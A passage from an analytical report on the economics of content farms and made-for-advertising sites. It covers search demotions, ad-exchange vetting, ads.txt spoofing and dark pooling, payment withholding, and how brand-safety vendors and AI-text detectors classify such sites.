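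In February 2011, Google released Panda, an update that moved low-quality pages down its search results. eHow fared well under the first version but lost heavily after another in April, according to Search Engine Land's *Panda Update*. Sistrix, a search-analysis firm, estimated that eHow's search visibility, which depends on how high a site ranks rather than how many people click, fell by 66%. eHow's owner, Demand Media, called that figure "significantly overstated" in a statement reported by Adweek's *Demand Media*. Hitwise estimated that the company's share of all visits leaving Google fell by 40% between early January and mid-April, according to SEO Book's *Why Was Demand Media Torched by Google?*. Demand Media reported a 20% fall in visits from search. About a year after the update, Adweek's *Google's 'Panda' Still a Bear for Demand Media* put the company's losses at 25% of its web traffic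 and four-fifths of its share price.

This is a reason for caution about the newer cases. Gabe's counts of lost queries and Ray's traffic figures also come from outside firms that estimate a site's performance from its rankings, so the real loss of visits could be smaller.

The decline continued for years. eHow's American visitors fell 34%, from 70.5 million in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013, according to the Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*. socalTECH's *Demand Media Sees Steep Drop In Content Revenues, Cuts Staff* (2015) reported that Demand Media's content revenue was $15.9 million in the third quarter of 2015, less than half the $33.6 million of a year earlier. The company blamed falling traffic to eHow and lower income from each ad. Without a similar company unaffected by Panda for comparison, it is hard to say how much of the later decline Google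 caused.

Panda therefore weakened a large content farm, but this took years. Demand Media also had to pay thousands of freelancers. If a farm that spends $2.25 per article lost a quarter of its visitors, an article that had earned $9 would earn $6.75, and the owner would still have good reason to publish more.

### Facebook's ban on ads from fake-news sites

A platform can also refuse to run ads that send visitors to a site. In November 2016, Facebook banned ads that linked to fake-news sites. Chiou and Tucker (2018), in *Fake News and Advertising on Social Media*, measured how the ban affected the sharing of false stories about childhood vaccines. Their results cover only misinformation sites.

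Twitter did not change its advertising policy at the time, so the researchers used it as a comparison. In January 2017, they searched Hoaxy, a search engine for stories from sites that often publish false claims, and recorded how many times people had shared each article on Facebook and Twitter. This produced 354 observations, half from each platform. They then compared articles published before and after Facebook's ban, adjusting for each article's age, month of publication and vaccine.

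Shares on Facebook fell to about 75% below the level expected from the change on Twitter. The estimated effect on the logarithm of shares was −1.415, and e^−1.415 is about 0.24. Given the standard error of 0.461, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

Chiou and Tucker checked that sharing on Facebook had not already been falling relative to Twitter in the four months before the ban. They also ran a placebo test on stories about less controversial subjects, such as ear infections, and found no statistically significant effect. This test is weaker than it sounds because the estimate for those stories was still a fall of about 45%, and they came from the same kinds of site, whose ads Facebook had also banned. The paper gives two figures for the share of vaccine articles published after the ban, nearly 20% in the text and 64% in a table. If Facebook took other steps against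 false news in the same weeks, the estimated effect of the ban would include theirs.

Even a 75% fall in shares might not have cost the sites much money. Chiou and Tucker did not measure visits or income, but they report that Facebook supplied 13% of the sites' traffic. If visits from Facebook fell as much as shares did, the sites would have lost about a tenth of their traffic. Tucker later said that individuals spread most vaccine misinformation by sharing it without paid promotion, according to Nieman Lab's *If Facebook wants to stop the spread of anti-vaxxers* (2019).

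An MFA site that buys nearly all its visitors has more to lose. Few people are likely to share a 56-slide article about moles, so if Facebook refused the site's ads and the owner couldn't open a new advertising account, they would have to buy clicks elsewhere or close the site. The study does not test this, but it is likely, because the site makes money only when it buys visitors for less than it earns from showing them ads.

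### New domains and mistaken demotions

An owner whose site loses its ranking can start another. Southern (2026), in *Google Says Old Low-Value Pages May Affect Site Recovery*, reports John Mueller of Google warning that Google's systems may keep judging a site by its old low-value pages, and that showing value again takes time and effort. This gives a farm's owner a reason to abandon the domain instead of cleaning it up. DeepSee's list of AI slop domains grew from 96,791 to 221,194 in about a year, although some of that growth may be due to better detection.

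Demotion under Google's policy does the most damage to farms that buy established publications and the least to those that buy clicks. A company like Brown Brothers Media loses the readers and rankings it paid for when it bought the site, and a new domain would have neither. An operator like AutoBait's, who buys clicks, can copy the template and articles to another address for almost nothing.

Stricter enforcement would also hit more legitimate publishers. Ray writes in Search Engine Journal that many small publishers lost traffic in Google's 2023 and 2024 updates, including some that published original articles by human writers. Their pages probably followed search-optimisation formulas too closely. Many had still not recovered by 2026. Nobody has published a reliable count of these mistakes, so the number of good sites Google demotes for each farm it catches is unknown. In *Prediction*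 (2026), Ray expects Google's next large update to target scaled AI content and fake authors. Invented bylines like those at Brown Brothers Media may be easier to identify than an owner's intent to manipulate rankings.

### How AI answers change the choice of source

Google's AI-written summaries reduce visits to good and bad sites alike. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared search visits to English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French, before and after Google introduced the summaries in the United States in May 2024. English visits fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google didn't show a summary for every search, so the effect on searches that did show one was probably larger. Rijo cites a randomised study in which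 the summaries cut clicks to publishers by 39.8%.

Chatbots may further reduce visits from search engines. Shi and colleagues found that households' weekly searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo fell by about 39% in the months after they started using ChatGPT. The households chose when to start, so other changes in their habits could explain part of the fall.

Cheap articles help farms withstand these losses. If summaries took away 40% of an article's 1,000 expected visits, it would earn $5.40 instead of $9, still more than twice the $2.25 it cost. A publisher that pays writers has a much smaller profit margin. But a farm that answers simple factual questions could lose far more visits than average, because a summary can answer them completely. Its owner has a reason to switch to celebrity stories and slideshows, which people open for entertainment, and to find visitors through Discover, social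 posts or bought clicks. An owner who relies entirely on bought clicks doesn't depend on Google's rankings, but can lose every visitor if the companies that sell the clicks refuse the ads.

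## How the sites enter ad exchanges, and how exchanges can remove them

A site earns nothing from its visitors until a company agrees to sell its ad space. The simplest choice for a new site is an ad network, which gathers space from many small sites and sells it for them. Google's AdSense is the best known. A site with more visitors can apply to an exchange for its own account, or join an intermediary that already has one. Any of these companies can reject a site, or remove it later and withhold some of its earnings.

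### From application to first payment

Before a new site can show ads through AdSense, Google checks the owner's payment details, such as the address and phone number, and reviews the site against its rules. According to Google's *Connect your site to AdSense*, the review covers the entire site and usually takes a few days, but can take two to four weeks.

A site is already showing ads when Google asks its owner for proof of identity. According to Google's *Steps to getting paid*, Google asks once the ads have earned $10, and the owner has 45 days to send the proof. Google then mails a PIN to the owner's address and pays nothing until the owner enters it. The balance must also reach a minimum, which is $100 in Google's example. Google pays each month's earnings between the 21st and the 26th of the following month. At 0.9 cents for a one-page visit, a site needs about 1,100 visits to earn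 $10 and about 11,000 to earn $100.

The wait for payment matters most to an owner who buys visitors. The slideshow site in Rijo's example spends $5,000 a day on clicks. If it started on 1 March, its first payment would arrive on 21 April at the earliest. By then the owner would have spent $255,000 on clicks over 51 days, all of it from cash or credit. An owner who gets visitors for free would have paid only for articles.

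Google announced in *Evolving how publishers monetize with AdSense* that AdSense would pay mainly by the impression instead of the click, which suits a slideshow that shows each visitor dozens of ads.

Some exchanges refuse sites with too few visitors. Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (2022) explain in *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* that such a site can instead join an intermediary that sells ad space for many sites through one account. Google's programme of this kind, Multiple Customer Management, lets a partner company manage the ad space of its client sites. Vekaria and colleagues could not tell from Google's public documents whether Google or the partner is responsible for checking the clients' content, which would go unchecked if each assumed the other had done it.

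### What Google's rules require of machine-written pages

Google allows ads on machine-written pages if a person has reviewed them. Its rule on copied content bars ads on pages with "Automatically generated content without manual review or curation" and on articles that a site has copied and reworded without adding anything of value. Its rule on low-value content also requires manual review, and Google may limit or stop ads on low-value pages until the owner improves them.

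Neither rule specifies how much review is enough. AutoBait's templated slideshows would presumably fail, but the Quartz reporter who published more than 50 AI-assisted stories a day would probably pass. Brown Brothers Media announced that human editors would approve its new articles, which may be all the rules require. Google's reviewers also cannot directly see whether anyone read an article before it went online. Mistakes such as the leftover chatbot text on Space Daily are strong evidence that nobody did, but most generated articles contain no such obvious mistakes.

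Google could enforce some of its other rules more easily, because a reviewer wouldn't have to decide whether software wrote the text. Google forbids pages with more ads than content, which a reviewer can check by counting banners. An AutoBait slide with one picture, one paragraph and eight banners would probably break that rule. Google also bars content that "misrepresents, misstates, or conceals information about the publisher, the content creator", which seems to describe the invented bylines at Brown Brothers Media. A reviewer can check a byline by looking up the writer's name.

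The timing of a review also matters. Brown Brothers Media bought publications that had published ordinary journalism for years, so anyone who reviewed those sites before the sale would have found little wrong.

### How a bidder checks who is selling

IAB Tech Lab introduced ads.txt in 2017 to stop domain spoofing, in which a site offers its ad space under a better-known site's address. A site's ads.txt file lists the exchanges that may sell its space and the site's account number at each. An exchange's sellers.json file lists the accounts it pays. The supply-chain record in a bid request lists each company that handled the sale.

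Suppose a gardening magazine at greenhouse.example sells through an exchange at adx.example, where its account number is 4471. The three records would contain these entries:

| Record | Who supplies it | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| ads.txt | The magazine | adx.example, 4471, DIRECT |
| sellers.json | The exchange | 4471, PUBLISHER, greenhouse.example |
| Supply-chain record | The companies selling the impression | adx.example, 4471 |

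When the shoe company's DSP receives a request to bid on the magazine's space, it looks for the exchange and account number in the magazine's ads.txt. It then checks in the exchange's sellers.json that account 4471 belongs to the magazine. If a reseller took part, the supply-chain record has another entry, and the DSP checks the reseller's sellers.json too. According to DoubleVerify, strict DSPs block a request from an unlisted seller, while others only mark it as risky.

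A match shows that the site authorised the seller, but gives the DSP no information about the articles. A content farm with its own account and an accurate ads.txt passes every check. Once an exchange or buyer has identified one farm, it may be able to use the account number in the files to find the owner's other sites.

### Synthetic Echo

DoubleVerify's *The Rise of AI-Generated Slop Sites* (2025) exposed a network of more than 200 sites and named it Synthetic Echo. Most of the sites published AI-generated articles, and many had addresses, such as nbcsportz.com, cbsnews2.com and 247bbcnews.com, that resembled those of well-known broadcasters. Dozens had "sport" in the address, probably because advertisers consider sport safer than news. One site rewrote articles from Bleacher Report, a sports publication, and ran them beside ads from large retailers. According to AdExchanger's *AI Slop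 Spoofs Popular Sports Sites*, Wired found that the advertising technology companies Criteo and Sharethrough had served banners on many of the sites.

A site with a lookalike address can pass an ads.txt check. Software compares addresses letter by letter, so it treats nbcsportz.com as separate from NBC's real site and looks up the ads.txt file at nbcsportz.com, which the farm's owner wrote. The address is most likely to fool an exchange employee approving an account or an advertiser skimming a list of a thousand sites where its ads ran.

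In May 2025, DoubleVerify reported that the network's sites had nearly identical ads.txt files, which included passages from the files of real publishers. The file at nbcsportz.com shared sections with the files of CNN and Sri Lanka's Daily Mirror. DoubleVerify argues that the owners copied these lines so that exchanges and DSPs would mistake the sites for part of a trusted network.

The copied lines would not earn the sites anything directly, because each contains another company's account number and, as Vekaria and colleagues point out, the exchange pays whoever owns the account. Copying helps only if a platform trusts a file because of the names in it and doesn't check the numbers. Some of the matches may also be innocent, since two sites that use the same intermediary need the same lines. Copying also makes the sites easier to find. DoubleVerify found more of the network's sites by searching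 for repeated files, and exchanges could run the same search.

Estimates of how common this is need care. Digiday's *‘We’re seeing an immense uplift in the scale’* gives 100 as the number of sites found with copied entries, but DoubleVerify (2025) counts more than 100 cases of ads.txt deception of any kind since 2017. That total includes older schemes. In one from 2018, bots visited fake copies of real sites, and the operators sold the ad space under the real sites' addresses through resellers that the real publishers had authorised. The publishers' ads.txt files were accurate, but nobody had checked that the space came from the site named in the request.

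Most of the lookalike addresses that DoubleVerify identified were later blocked, according to Radioinfo Asia's *AI generated fake websites exploit ad industry protection tools*, but new sites kept appearing. Several of the imitated publishers said they planned legal action. DoubleVerify also found that a popular exclusion list from a large DSP omitted over 90% of the AI-generated sites DoubleVerify was tracking. DoubleVerify sells an alternative to such lists, so it had a reason to publicise that result.

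### Dark pooling

Related sites can legitimately share a seller account. If the gardening magazine opens a second site about houseplants, both can list account 4471, and the exchange pays the same company for both. When unrelated sites share an account, the industry calls it dark pooling.

Suppose a content farm also lists account 4471, with the magazine's agreement. The farm's ads.txt authorises the account and the exchange recognises the number, so the basic checks succeed. The only warning sign is that sellers.json gives the magazine's address while the request comes from a different site. A DSP that rejected every such mismatch would also reject the houseplant site. It could tell the two apart only with a public list of every site that belongs to each account, which does not exist.

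The exchange pays the account's owner, so a farm that uses someone else's account needs the owner to pass on its share. The owner is often an intermediary with one account for all its clients. A respectable site can therefore share an account with a farm without knowing it.

Pooling does not by itself hide a site's address, so an advertiser can still avoid a farm on its exclusion list if the request gives the farm's true address. But an advertiser that relies on the exchange's approval of the account may be relying on a review of a different site. If the request also gives a false address, the advertiser may never discover where the ad ran. One brand told Vekaria and colleagues that a misinformation site carrying its ad did not appear in its DSP's logs, and that it suspected dark pooling.

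### What the audits found

Academic audits have measured these ties for misinformation sites. Their main data date from 2021 and 2022, before cheap text generators were common, so they show how well exchanges enforced their rules then but not how many content farms get in now.

Papadogiannakis, Markatos and colleagues (2023), in *Who Funds Misinformation?*, compiled a list of 1,044 fake-news sites and 1,368 reliable news sites and visited them in December 2021. Only 198 of the fake-news sites had a valid ads.txt file. Of those, 80.8% listed a direct account (one the site's owner controls) with Google, 52.5% with AppNexus and 49.0% with Index Exchange. Since a site can write anything in its own file, the team also checked the account numbers against the exchanges' sellers.json files, and the shares fell only to 74.3%, 46.0% and 47.0%. The same three companies had ties through resellers with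 more than 60% of the sites.

These percentages cover only sites with an ads.txt file. The 80.8% with a direct Google account comes to 160 sites, or about 15% of the full list. The share that earned money through Google may be higher, because sites without the file can also sell ads. Of all the fake-news sites the team crawled, 84% contacted Google's advertising or tracking domains, but tracking alone does not earn a site money.

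Exchanges differed in how many of these sites they worked with. Yahoo had direct ties with 68% of the reliable news sites but only 30% of the fake ones. Revcontent, an ad network, ranked fifth among the fake-news sites and 51st among the reliable ones. Yahoo may have been stricter, or fake-news owners may have applied to it less often. Papadogiannakis and colleagues repeated the crawl in January 2023 and found 262 fake-news sites with the file. Of these, 83.9% listed a direct account with Google, so there was no sign that Google had become stricter.

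To study shared accounts, Vekaria and colleagues collected ads.txt files in February 2022 from about 20,000 popular sites and from the sites on a list of 669 misinformation sites. They found about 79,000 account numbers that appeared in more than one site's file. About 8,700 of these appeared in the file of at least one misinformation site.

A shared number in a file only suggests pooling, so the researchers also loaded each misinformation site twice and searched the advertising traffic for other companies' account numbers. This confirmed 297 pools on 38 exchanges. Google had issued the account numbers for 120 of them and PubMatic, another exchange, for 48. In 203 of the pools the sites had different owners, which made them dark pools. In 15 the sites had the same owner, and the researchers could not classify the other 79. The largest dark pool contained 47 misinformation sites and used a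 PubMatic account number that was missing from PubMatic's own sellers.json.

Vekaria and colleagues argue that misinformation sites "launder" their ad space in large pools that mix sites with different owners. Of the pools with a misinformation site, 85% were mixed in this way, compared with 41% of the rest. They were also larger, averaging 412 sites compared with 20. But a larger pool is more likely to include a misinformation site by chance and to have several owners, so the comparison doesn't show that these sites sought out mixed pools to disguise themselves. Many may have signed up with a large intermediary because it accepted almost anyone.

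The share of pools containing a misinformation site varied between intermediaries. It was about 12% for pools that used accounts owned by Google and 25% for those that used accounts owned by GumGum, an advertising company. TownNews, which serves local media, had 313 pools, and none contained a misinformation site. A company can therefore share accounts among many sites and still keep misinformation sites out, although this was easier for TownNews because local newspapers are easy to recognise.

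The researchers then visited each misinformation site ten times to see who was advertising. They recorded 4,246 ads, including some from 55 well-known organisations such as Nike, Microsoft and Harvard. More than half of the sites in a dark pool had ads from such brands, compared with less than a third of the others. Pooling may have helped sell the space, but larger and more commercial sites probably also join pools and attract brands more often. The researchers contacted the 55 organisations, and 11 replied. Eight had not known about the ads and did not want them there. Four confirmed they used a brand-safety service, which had not kept their ads off the sites.

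Lia Bozarth and Ceren Budak found that fake-news publishers relied on credible ad companies for their income, according to Papadogiannakis and colleagues. Vekaria and colleagues report that Bozarth and Budak also identified a separate group of "risky" exchanges that work with misinformation sites. If the credible companies refused these sites, the risky exchanges would probably still accept them, though perhaps with fewer bidders and lower prices.

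### Removing sites and shared accounts

An exchange's simplest response is to stop selling ads on a page or site. Papadogiannakis and colleagues found that fake-news sites with an ads.txt file had direct ties to 27 ad companies on average, so a site dropped by one can offer the same space through the others. If content farms have similar numbers of accounts, removal by one company would mostly reduce competition for their ad space, lowering the fill rate and the CPM. This could still be enough to close an arbitrage site, which starts to lose money if either falls by about 31%.

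A site stays online even if every exchange refuses it. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (Johansson, Enock and colleagues, 2022) therefore groups demonetization with measures that slow misinformation, such as lower rankings, and treats removal separately. The difference between demonetization and removal matters less for content farms, because their owners have little reason to keep publishing without revenue, while the owner of a misinformation site may continue for political reasons.

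Exchanges can also close the owner's account. If Google closes a publisher's AdSense account for policy reasons, it does not allow that publisher to open a new one. To enforce that ban, Google has to recognise a banned publisher who applies again, so identity checks are important even though they don't show what a site publishes. Alessandro de Zanche, a media consultant, told Digiday that exchanges and DSPs should require legal identification from everyone before letting them trade.

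Checks of this kind would also help exchanges find an owner's other sites. Papadogiannakis and colleagues linked about 114,500 sites through the advertising and analytics account numbers in their pages. In the groups that included a fake-news site, about 70% of the sites covered subjects other than news, such as entertainment and business. An exchange also has the owners' names and payment details, so it should be able to make these links more reliably than outside researchers can.

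Shared accounts are harder to deal with. If an exchange closed an average pool that included a misinformation site, about 411 other sites would lose that way of selling ads. Some might be small publishers that the exchange had refused to serve directly because they had too few visitors. The exchange could instead require the intermediary to drop the offending site and give each remaining client its own account number. Buyers could then block one site or judge its record without affecting the rest. Exchanges would have to keep many more records, and some would have to publish names they now keep confidential. Vekaria and colleagues found that Google kept the account owner's identity confidential in its sellers.json file for most of the mixed pools they confirmed.

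### Withholding payment

Closing an owner's account takes away only future profits, but withholding money already earned as well can make the whole venture unprofitable. When Google closes an AdSense account for breaking its rules, it holds all payments for 30 days while it works out how much of the balance came from violations. It deducts that amount, refunds it to advertisers "where appropriate and possible", and pays the owner the rest. According to an older Google help page, Google can withhold at most the last 60 days' earnings. Google can also make deductions from an account that stays open, and the owner cannot appeal them.

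The amount Google holds depends on the date because it pays monthly. Just before a payment on 21 April, it holds all of March's earnings and 20 days of April's. For the slideshow site, which earns $7,200 a day from its ads, that is $367,200. The owner keeps $2,200 a day after paying for clicks. If Google withheld the full amount, the site would need to have run for 167 days to break even.

A site that doesn't pay for visitors would break even sooner. If it also earned $7,200 a day and spent a quarter of that on articles, as in the example of the $2.25 article that earns $9, it would take 68 days. Both figures assume that the site sells all its ads through AdSense and that Google links all the earnings to violations. If Google closed the account at the end of 21 April, just after making the payment, Google would hold only 21 days' earnings. The slideshow site would then break even after 69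 days and the other site after 28.

These examples suggest that a network can leave a farm's owner with a loss if it closes the account within two months and withholds the money, but usually cannot if it takes a year. Withholding could also improve the vetting of shared accounts. If an exchange took refunds from the intermediary's balance, the intermediary would lose money by accepting a farm, and so would have a reason to check its clients.

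Advertisers might not get all their money back. The site received 62 cents of each dollar the shoe company spent. If the exchange refunded only that share, the agency, the DSP and the exchange would keep their fees for placing the ad on a site that broke the rules.

### What a removal costs the exchange

When an exchange removes a site, it loses its commission on the site's ads. According to Google's *AdSense revenue share*, publishers keep 80% of what remains after the buying platform's fee, or about 68% of the advertiser's money if the advertiser used Google Ads. The table shows the commission on a site that earns $7,200 a day, if a single company sells all its ads.

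| How the site sells its ads | Commission | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| AdSense, with another company's buying platform | 20% after the platform's fee | $1,800 |
| AdSense, with Google Ads | About 32% of the advertiser's money | About $3,390 |
| An exchange charging the fee in the shoe company's budget | 10.4 cents for every 62 cents the site receives | About $1,210 |

These figures are upper limits, because the advertiser still has the money. If the shoe company's DSP spends it on the gardening magazine through the same exchange, the exchange earns about the same commission as before. It loses commission only on money that moves to a rival exchange or that the advertiser decides not to spend.

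Papadogiannakis and colleagues conclude that ad companies put profit ahead of a safer web. Their data show that the companies worked with fake-news sites, but not why. De Zanche went further, telling Digiday that if the industry fixed the problem, "the business models of most ad tech companies would collapse". That would happen only if advertisers sharply cut their total spending once the cheap impressions were gone. If they moved their budgets to better sites, the companies would lose much less.

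When only one exchange removes a farm, the farm's other exchanges can still sell the same space to the same DSPs. The exchange that removed it loses commission, while the farm keeps most of its income. If the large exchanges removed the farm together, none of them would lose the farm's business to another, and the farm would have few buyers left. DoubleVerify advises exchanges to share what they know about fraudulent sellers so that the same people cannot return under new domains. For that to work, exchanges would have to share the identity of the person they paid as well as the site's address.

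## How brand-safety vendors classify sites, and what they miss

Advertisers can refuse to buy ad space on a content farm that no exchange has removed, but they have to recognise it first. Few could do this by hand. The lower half of the advertisers in ANA's benchmark ran ads on 67,049 domains and apps in one quarter, according to PPC Land's *AI slop wins premium grades 70% of the time* (2026). Advertisers therefore pay brand-safety vendors to classify sites for them. These vendors include DoubleVerify, which exposed AutoBait and DreamScheme, and its rival Integral Ad Science (IAS).

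### Checks before and after the bid

Before bidding, a DSP relies on labels that a vendor has already given to sites and pages. Google's *About Integral Ad Science's media quality verification* explains that Google's DSP looks up IAS's classification of each impression's address before deciding whether to bid. A content farm that launched the same day may not have a label yet.

After the bid, the vendor's code loads with the ad. It can report where the ad ran and, if the advertiser chooses, block it from unsuitable pages. Vendors also correct the bill for some worthless impressions. Tushnet (2026), a law professor, writes in *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* that DoubleVerify removes ordinary bot visits from the number of ads a customer pays for, and reports malicious ones so the customer can ask for a refund. When a person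 sees an ad on a content farm, the advertiser normally still pays, because the visit didn't come from a bot.

### Why a farm passes most of the tests

Vendors test for four different things, and three of the tests have little to do with how a site produces its articles.

| Test | What the vendor checks | How a typical farm does |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Whether the visitor was a person or a bot | Passes, because the visitors are people |
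| Viewability | Whether the ad appeared on screen | Passes, because the layout keeps ads in view |
| Suitability | Whether the page contains sex, violence, hate speech or similar material | Passes, because the articles are bland |
| MFA or AI content | How the site gets visitors, arranges ads and produces text | May fail |

In the July 2026 analysis of AI slop by ANA and its partners, more than 70% of the slop earned a premium grade. TAG (2026) reported that 0.05% of visits to slop were invalid, compared with 0.32% for clean sites. The most common subjects included parenting, travel, recipes and hairstyles, which few advertisers would want to avoid.

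Good scores may also raise the price of ad space. Advertisers paid $7.08 per thousand verified impressions on slop sites, compared with $6.15 on clean sites. In 2023, by contrast, ANA found that space on MFA sites was 25% cheaper than elsewhere. Buyers therefore can't rely on a low price as a warning sign.

A better sign is a templated design, which the analysis found on 30% of slop and 1.2% of clean inventory. But a vendor that blocked only templated sites would miss the other 70% of slop. Detecting machine-written text isn't enough either, because none of the vendors consulted defined slop simply as AI-generated content. For example, they excluded automated sports scores and articles to which a human editor had added something original.

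### Labels for MFA sites and machine-written pages

DoubleVerify began offering a way to avoid MFA sites in September 2023, and in early 2024 it divided them into high, medium and low tiers. According to Rijo, DoubleVerify scores sites on ad density, traffic sources and how they create content. AdTech Today notes that a publisher with many direct and search visitors can fall outside DoubleVerify's definition. Brown Brothers Media might have escaped the label for that reason.

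Integral Ad Science (IAS) uses a category called "ad clutter", which is broader than made-for-advertising (MFA). Its *Pros and Cons of Generative AI for Programmatic Advertisers* lists the signals its model considers, including the number of ads, how often they refresh, autoplay videos, templated designs, and plagiarised or AI-generated content. IAS calls a cluttered site MFA only if it also buys cheap traffic. An advertiser that blocks both categories could avoid a cluttered content farm that doesn't pay for its visitors, but might still pay for ads on a farm with a cleaner layout.

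DoubleVerify and IAS have since added categories for low-quality AI content. DoubleVerify launched its category in December 2024 and now sells it as AI SlopStopper. Advertisers on more than 30 buying platforms, including Amazon and The Trade Desk, can apply it before they bid and get reports afterwards. IAS made its category generally available in May 2026, according to PPC Land's *IAS makes AI slop avoidance generally available with hard performance data* (2026). At launch, both categories covered only English text on websites, so a network like DreamScheme, which drew visitors from Brazil and France, could have escaped them with pages in other languages.

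IAS supported its launch with data on more than a billion impressions over four days. Ads outside the new category produced 49% more clicks and sales per impression, and each click or sale cost 24% less. These figures imply that impressions outside the category cost about 13% more (1.49 × 0.76 ≈ 1.13), the opposite of what the ANA analysis found about prices. PPC Land points out that this was not a controlled experiment, so the two groups of ads may have differed in other ways, such as their targeting. The data also don't measure how often IAS mislabels pages.

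### The NewsGuard and Pangram feed

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, launched a data feed of "AI Content Farms" in March 2026 with Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI text. NewsGuard (2026) puts a site in the feed if it meets three criteria:

- Pangram's software finds that AI produced a substantial portion of the content.
- The site does not clearly disclose this.
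- An average reader would assume that people wrote the articles.

Pangram's software flags automated content farms, and NewsGuard's analysts then review the results to remove mistakes. Advertisers can use the resulting feed to exclude these sites before bidding in The Trade Desk and other buying platforms, or license it directly. One site in the feed, News 24, published a false story that Coca-Cola, which was not a Super Bowl sponsor, had threatened to withdraw its sponsorship of the game. Ads from AT&T, Expedia and other large brands ran alongside the story.

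The feed's definition differs from this report's in that it excludes farms that clearly label their articles as AI-generated, even if nobody edits them, and can include propaganda sites that earn nothing from ads. NewsGuard linked 358 of the roughly 3,000 sites to a pro-Russian influence operation. The feed also concentrates on news and information, so an advertiser that wants to avoid machine-written recipes and quizzes probably needs another list.

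### How often text detectors are wrong

A detector can wrongly flag human writing (a false positive) or fail to flag machine writing (a miss). The best commercial detectors rarely produce false positives. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. The open-source tools they tested wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text. They used 1,992 human passages, including news articles and blog posts, and machine-written passages from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*. Newer models have since overtaken these.

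Later tests mostly agree about false positives. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, on 200 human-written texts, and neither made a mistake, but a sample that small can't rule out a true error rate of about 1.5%. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and ranked Pangram first with an overall score of 0.982, followed by GPTZero at 0.909. Originality.ai caught a high share of AI text but also flagged more human writing, which is a reason to be careful with its figures on the sites Google penalised in 2024.

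Misses are more common when AI rewrites a person's text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts but missed 26.5% of AI-rewritten abstracts in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences. The miss rate depended strongly on which version of a language model had rewritten them. A detector might likewise miss many pages on the Synthetic Echo site that reworded Bleacher Report's articles. AutoBait's slides would probably be easier to catch because they were written from a template.

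Detectors also struggle with text that is partly human and partly machine-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero had very low false-positive rates when only the label "AI" counted as a detection, but much higher rates when "mixed" counted too. A vendor that wants to catch farms that lightly edit their machine-written text therefore has to accept wrongly flagging more honest writers.

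Even good AI-text detectors can disagree about whether a news article is AI-generated. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used GPTZero to check 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 it had labelled human. The two tools agreed on 88.2% of the articles. In 108 of the 118 disagreements, Pangram had called the article AI-generated and GPTZero had called it human. There was no independent record of whether a person or an AI wrote these articles, so the comparison can't show which tool was wrong.

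### From one article to 100,000 sites

Even a small error rate matters when most sites are legitimate. Suppose a vendor checks 100,000 sites, of which 3,000 are content farms. Its detector catches 95% of the farms and wrongly flags 1% of the other sites. It would flag 2,850 farms and 970 other sites, so about a quarter of the flagged sites would not be content farms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
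|---|---|---|---|
| Content farms | 2,850 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Other sites | 970 | 96,030 | 97,000 |
| Total | 3,820 | 96,180 | 100,000 |

Suppose a detector checks 100,000 sites, 3,000 of which are content farms. If it catches 95% of the farms and wrongly flags 1% of the other sites, about a quarter of its flags will be wrong (970 of 3,820). If only 300 of the sites were farms, it would catch 285 and wrongly flag 997 other sites, so 78% of its flags would be wrong. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) warns of this problem and adds that detectors work best on clean prose, whereas web pages are full of menus and other clutter.

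Human review can correct the wrong flags. At 15 minutes a site, one person would need about 24 working weeks to review all 3,820 flagged sites. But the reviewer would never see the 150 farms that the detector missed, because it didn't flag them for review.

A vendor can also reduce both kinds of error by testing many articles from each site. Suppose it tests 20 and flags the site if the detector marks at least five as machine-written. If the detector wrongly marks 1% of human articles, a site written entirely by people would have about a 1 in 700,000 chance of being flagged. A site with only machine-written articles would almost always be caught, even if the detector missed 40% of them, because it would mark 12 of the 20 on average.

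Real errors are less random than this. If a detector mistakes one formulaic earnings report for AI text, it will probably make the same mistake about the site's other earnings reports. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) showed that detectors can reliably classify whole websites if the sites have substantial text beyond menus and standard notices. DreamScheme's pages of fake search results might not have enough.

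### The $10 million that one advertiser missed

A correct label doesn't help if the advertiser's money still reaches the site. Adalytics' *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members’ ads*, published in March 2024, examined the spending of a Fortune 500 company. The company's head of media believed that very little of its advertising had run on MFA sites in the second half of 2023, but Adalytics found that it had spent more than $10 million on them through open auctions, private marketplaces, direct purchases, social media and retailers' ad networks. If the sites received 62 cents of each dollar, they earned $6.2 million, about as much as five of Rijo's slideshow sites would earn in six months.

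Adalytics also found ads from hundreds of brands on MFA sites in January 2024, many of which carried code from DoubleVerify, IAS or another vendor. One reader saw 67 Charles Schwab ads monitored by DoubleVerify on a single page in less than ten minutes. Another saw 2,117 ads for H&R Block in less than an hour. At $1.50 per thousand ads, those ads would have earned the site about $3.18, over 60 times the 5 cents that a visitor costs in the slideshow example.

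DoubleVerify's *Upholding Accuracy* (2024) replied that the research had looked at 21 MFA sites and that DoubleVerify had already classified virtually all of them as MFA. Both accounts could be true, because the vendor's code may only have been measuring the ads, and some advertisers choose to monitor bad placements without blocking them. DoubleVerify had also launched its MFA category in mid-September 2023, so advertisers could not have used it for the first part of that half-year. The reply reasonably defends the labels, but it also means that an advertiser can pay a vendor and still fund sites the vendor has identified as MFA.

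Adalytics found no ads bought through The Trade Desk on MFA sites, and suggested that the platform's own rules may have kept them off. A rule that a DSP applies to every customer doesn't depend on each advertiser choosing the right settings.

### Ads on offensive pages

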